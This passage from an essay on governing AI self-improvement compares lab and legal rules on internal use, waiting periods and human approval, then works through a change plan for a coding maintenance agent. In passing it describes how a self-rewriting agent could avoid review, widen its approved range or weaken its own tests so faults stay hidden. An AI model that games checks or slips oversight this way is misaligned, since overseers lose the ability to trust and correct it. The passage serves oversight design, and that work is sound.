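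Anthropic and OpenAI both say that full automation should wait. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and that it is considering a policy change to preserve human control. Amar Ujala's *एआई खुद अपनी अगली पीढ़ी बनाएगा तो कौन रोकेगा?* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely.

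The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines two capability levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights at the first level, and stricter protection still at the second. It also calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before an external launch. For these two levels, DeepMind extended that requirement to large-scale internal deployment.

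The three thresholds are meant for deciding when a laboratory's ordinary safeguards are no longer enough. They would not help the invoicing company choose between Tuesday's script and Thursday's test. A laboratory would still need a rule about individual changes, both before and after it crosses a threshold.

### Which rules reach internal use

A rule that applies only at release can come too late for self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

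| Rule | What triggers it | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | A change to an authorised device | No, they concern devices on the market |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Only after the provider puts the system into service, which can include its own use; earlier research and testing are exempt |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability | Yes, including significant agents that only staff use |
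| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability | Yes, since the research threshold concerns work inside the company |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Capability | Yes, for large-scale deployment at the AI research levels |
| Anthropic's waiting period | A new frontier model | Yes, that is its purpose |
| Beijing statement | Any self-improvement or self-copying | Yes, it makes no distinction |

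The rules that most clearly cover work inside a laboratory are the ones companies wrote for themselves. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document showing how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It describes some of its internal practices under the Preparedness Framework as going beyond current legal requirements, so the company could presumably drop those without breaking the law. Calvin similarly complains in his list that the compliance framework Anthropic published alongside its own policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. The California law does cover some internal use, since it requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from that use.

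OpenAI has since added safety reviews that depend on how widely a model is used. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (sandboxed research, use by employees, and release), with a review before a model moves to the next one. These reviews should catch a dangerous model before most employees can use it. They are less well suited to an agent that stays at the second stage and gradually rewrites its own tools, because it would not trigger a new review. OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and it would have to rely on that monitoring to detect such changes.

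Anthropic's newest rule requires it to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time. The delay applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

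Burtsev's formula gives a rough idea of what such a wait would do. If the reproduction number is 1.2, as in the earlier example, and the wait simply lengthens each cycle, the minimum times for a laboratory's lead to double are:

| Length of the cycle without a wait | No wait | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 23 months | 25 months | 34 months |
| Four weeks | 3.5 months | 5 months | 15 months |

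A 14-day wait makes little difference to six-month cycles. It lengthens the four-week cycles in OpenAI's example by half, which slows the loop by a third. A fixed wait therefore has the largest effect when it is most needed, which is an advantage over a review that gets shorter in proportion to the cycle. But this calculation overstates the slowdown, because the previous model can keep working on research during the wait. The wait also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the new model closely.

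### The Beijing statement and RAND's proposals

The strictest rule is in the 2024 statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which scientists and governance experts from China and Western countries agreed on in Beijing. One of its several red lines bans AI systems from improving themselves, or creating new AI systems with similar or greater abilities, without explicit human approval and assistance. The ban sets no minimum size for an improvement. Read literally, it would require a person to approve and help with even a small one, such as a search script.

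If a person must approve each edit, the rule would forbid every self-improving system that merges changes automatically, including research runs in a sandbox. The rule is much easier to follow if she can approve a range of edits in advance, as the FDA does. The second reading seems more workable, but only if the system can't edit the criteria that define the range. Otherwise the system could widen the range after she approved it. The word "assistance" suggests that the signatories wanted people to do more than approve changes, though a company could argue that writing the plan and its tests counts as assistance.

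In RAND's report, Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of self-improvement as uncertain, so they propose policies that should perform well across a range of possible trajectories. They identify two gaps that such policies would need to address.

AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI performs, how much computing power they give to experiments AI directs, or how much of each model's improvement comes from ideas AI produced. Without these figures, outsiders can't easily check whether a company has crossed one of its own thresholds. The third figure would be especially useful because it is close to what Burtsev's transmitted share measures.

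The second gap is security. Research agents inside a laboratory have the same kind of access as trusted employees, including to sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of them could subtly influence later AI systems. This is a reason to control an agent's access even if its own proposals are good, since a reviewer who trusts the agent might not look for an outsider's change among them. Small companies face the same risk. Anyone who can alter the maintenance agent's instructions can propose changes to the invoicing product under the agent's name.

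### Who approves the maintenance agent's changes

The invoicing company could combine these ideas in a short change plan. It would move the agent's 40 test jobs to a repository that the agent can't edit, and release the product at ten, after the engineer has read her summary. The gate would hold any pull request that changes the tests. If a correct product fix needs a new expected total in a test, as Monday's did in the version where the old tests were wrong, the engineer would review the fix and the test together.

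The review workload should be manageable. If an agent opens thirty pull requests in a night, three of them change tests, and each of those takes a reviewer ten minutes, she spends half an hour on them. For the review to be useful, she would need to see the old and new versions of the test and a reason for the change that doesn't come from the agent, such as the tax rule for rounding.

Decisions about the gate would also go to a second person, because the engineer has to review the changes it holds and so has some interest in it holding fewer. The National Law Review suggests that companies name a senior individual who answers for a highly autonomous system and has the authority to pause it, much as financial firms name supervisors for trading software. Here, that person could be the head of engineering.

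| Change | Who approves it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A rounding fix in `src/` that passes the existing tests | The gate | It affects only the product, and the engineer can remove it before the ten o'clock release |
| A new search script in `agent/tools/` | The gate, using the 40 jobs that the agent can't edit; the engineer, if the script changes what the agent logs | It affects later edits, but the old script is easy to restore as long as the logs still show problems |
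| A note in `agent/memory.md` | Nobody for the first week; after that the note expires unless the engineer keeps it | Notes influence every run and no evaluator checks them, but most are useful only briefly |
| A rewritten product test | The engineer, before it merges | It applies to every later patch, and a weaker test can hide the faults that would lead to a rollback |
| A lower pass mark in `ci/merge.yml` | The engineer and the head of engineering | It loosens the check on all later changes to the agent |
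| A new model from the supplier | The head of engineering, after the company has repeated its tests with the new model | It can change the agent's behaviour on every task without any edit to the repository, and the company approved the other rules with the old model in mind |
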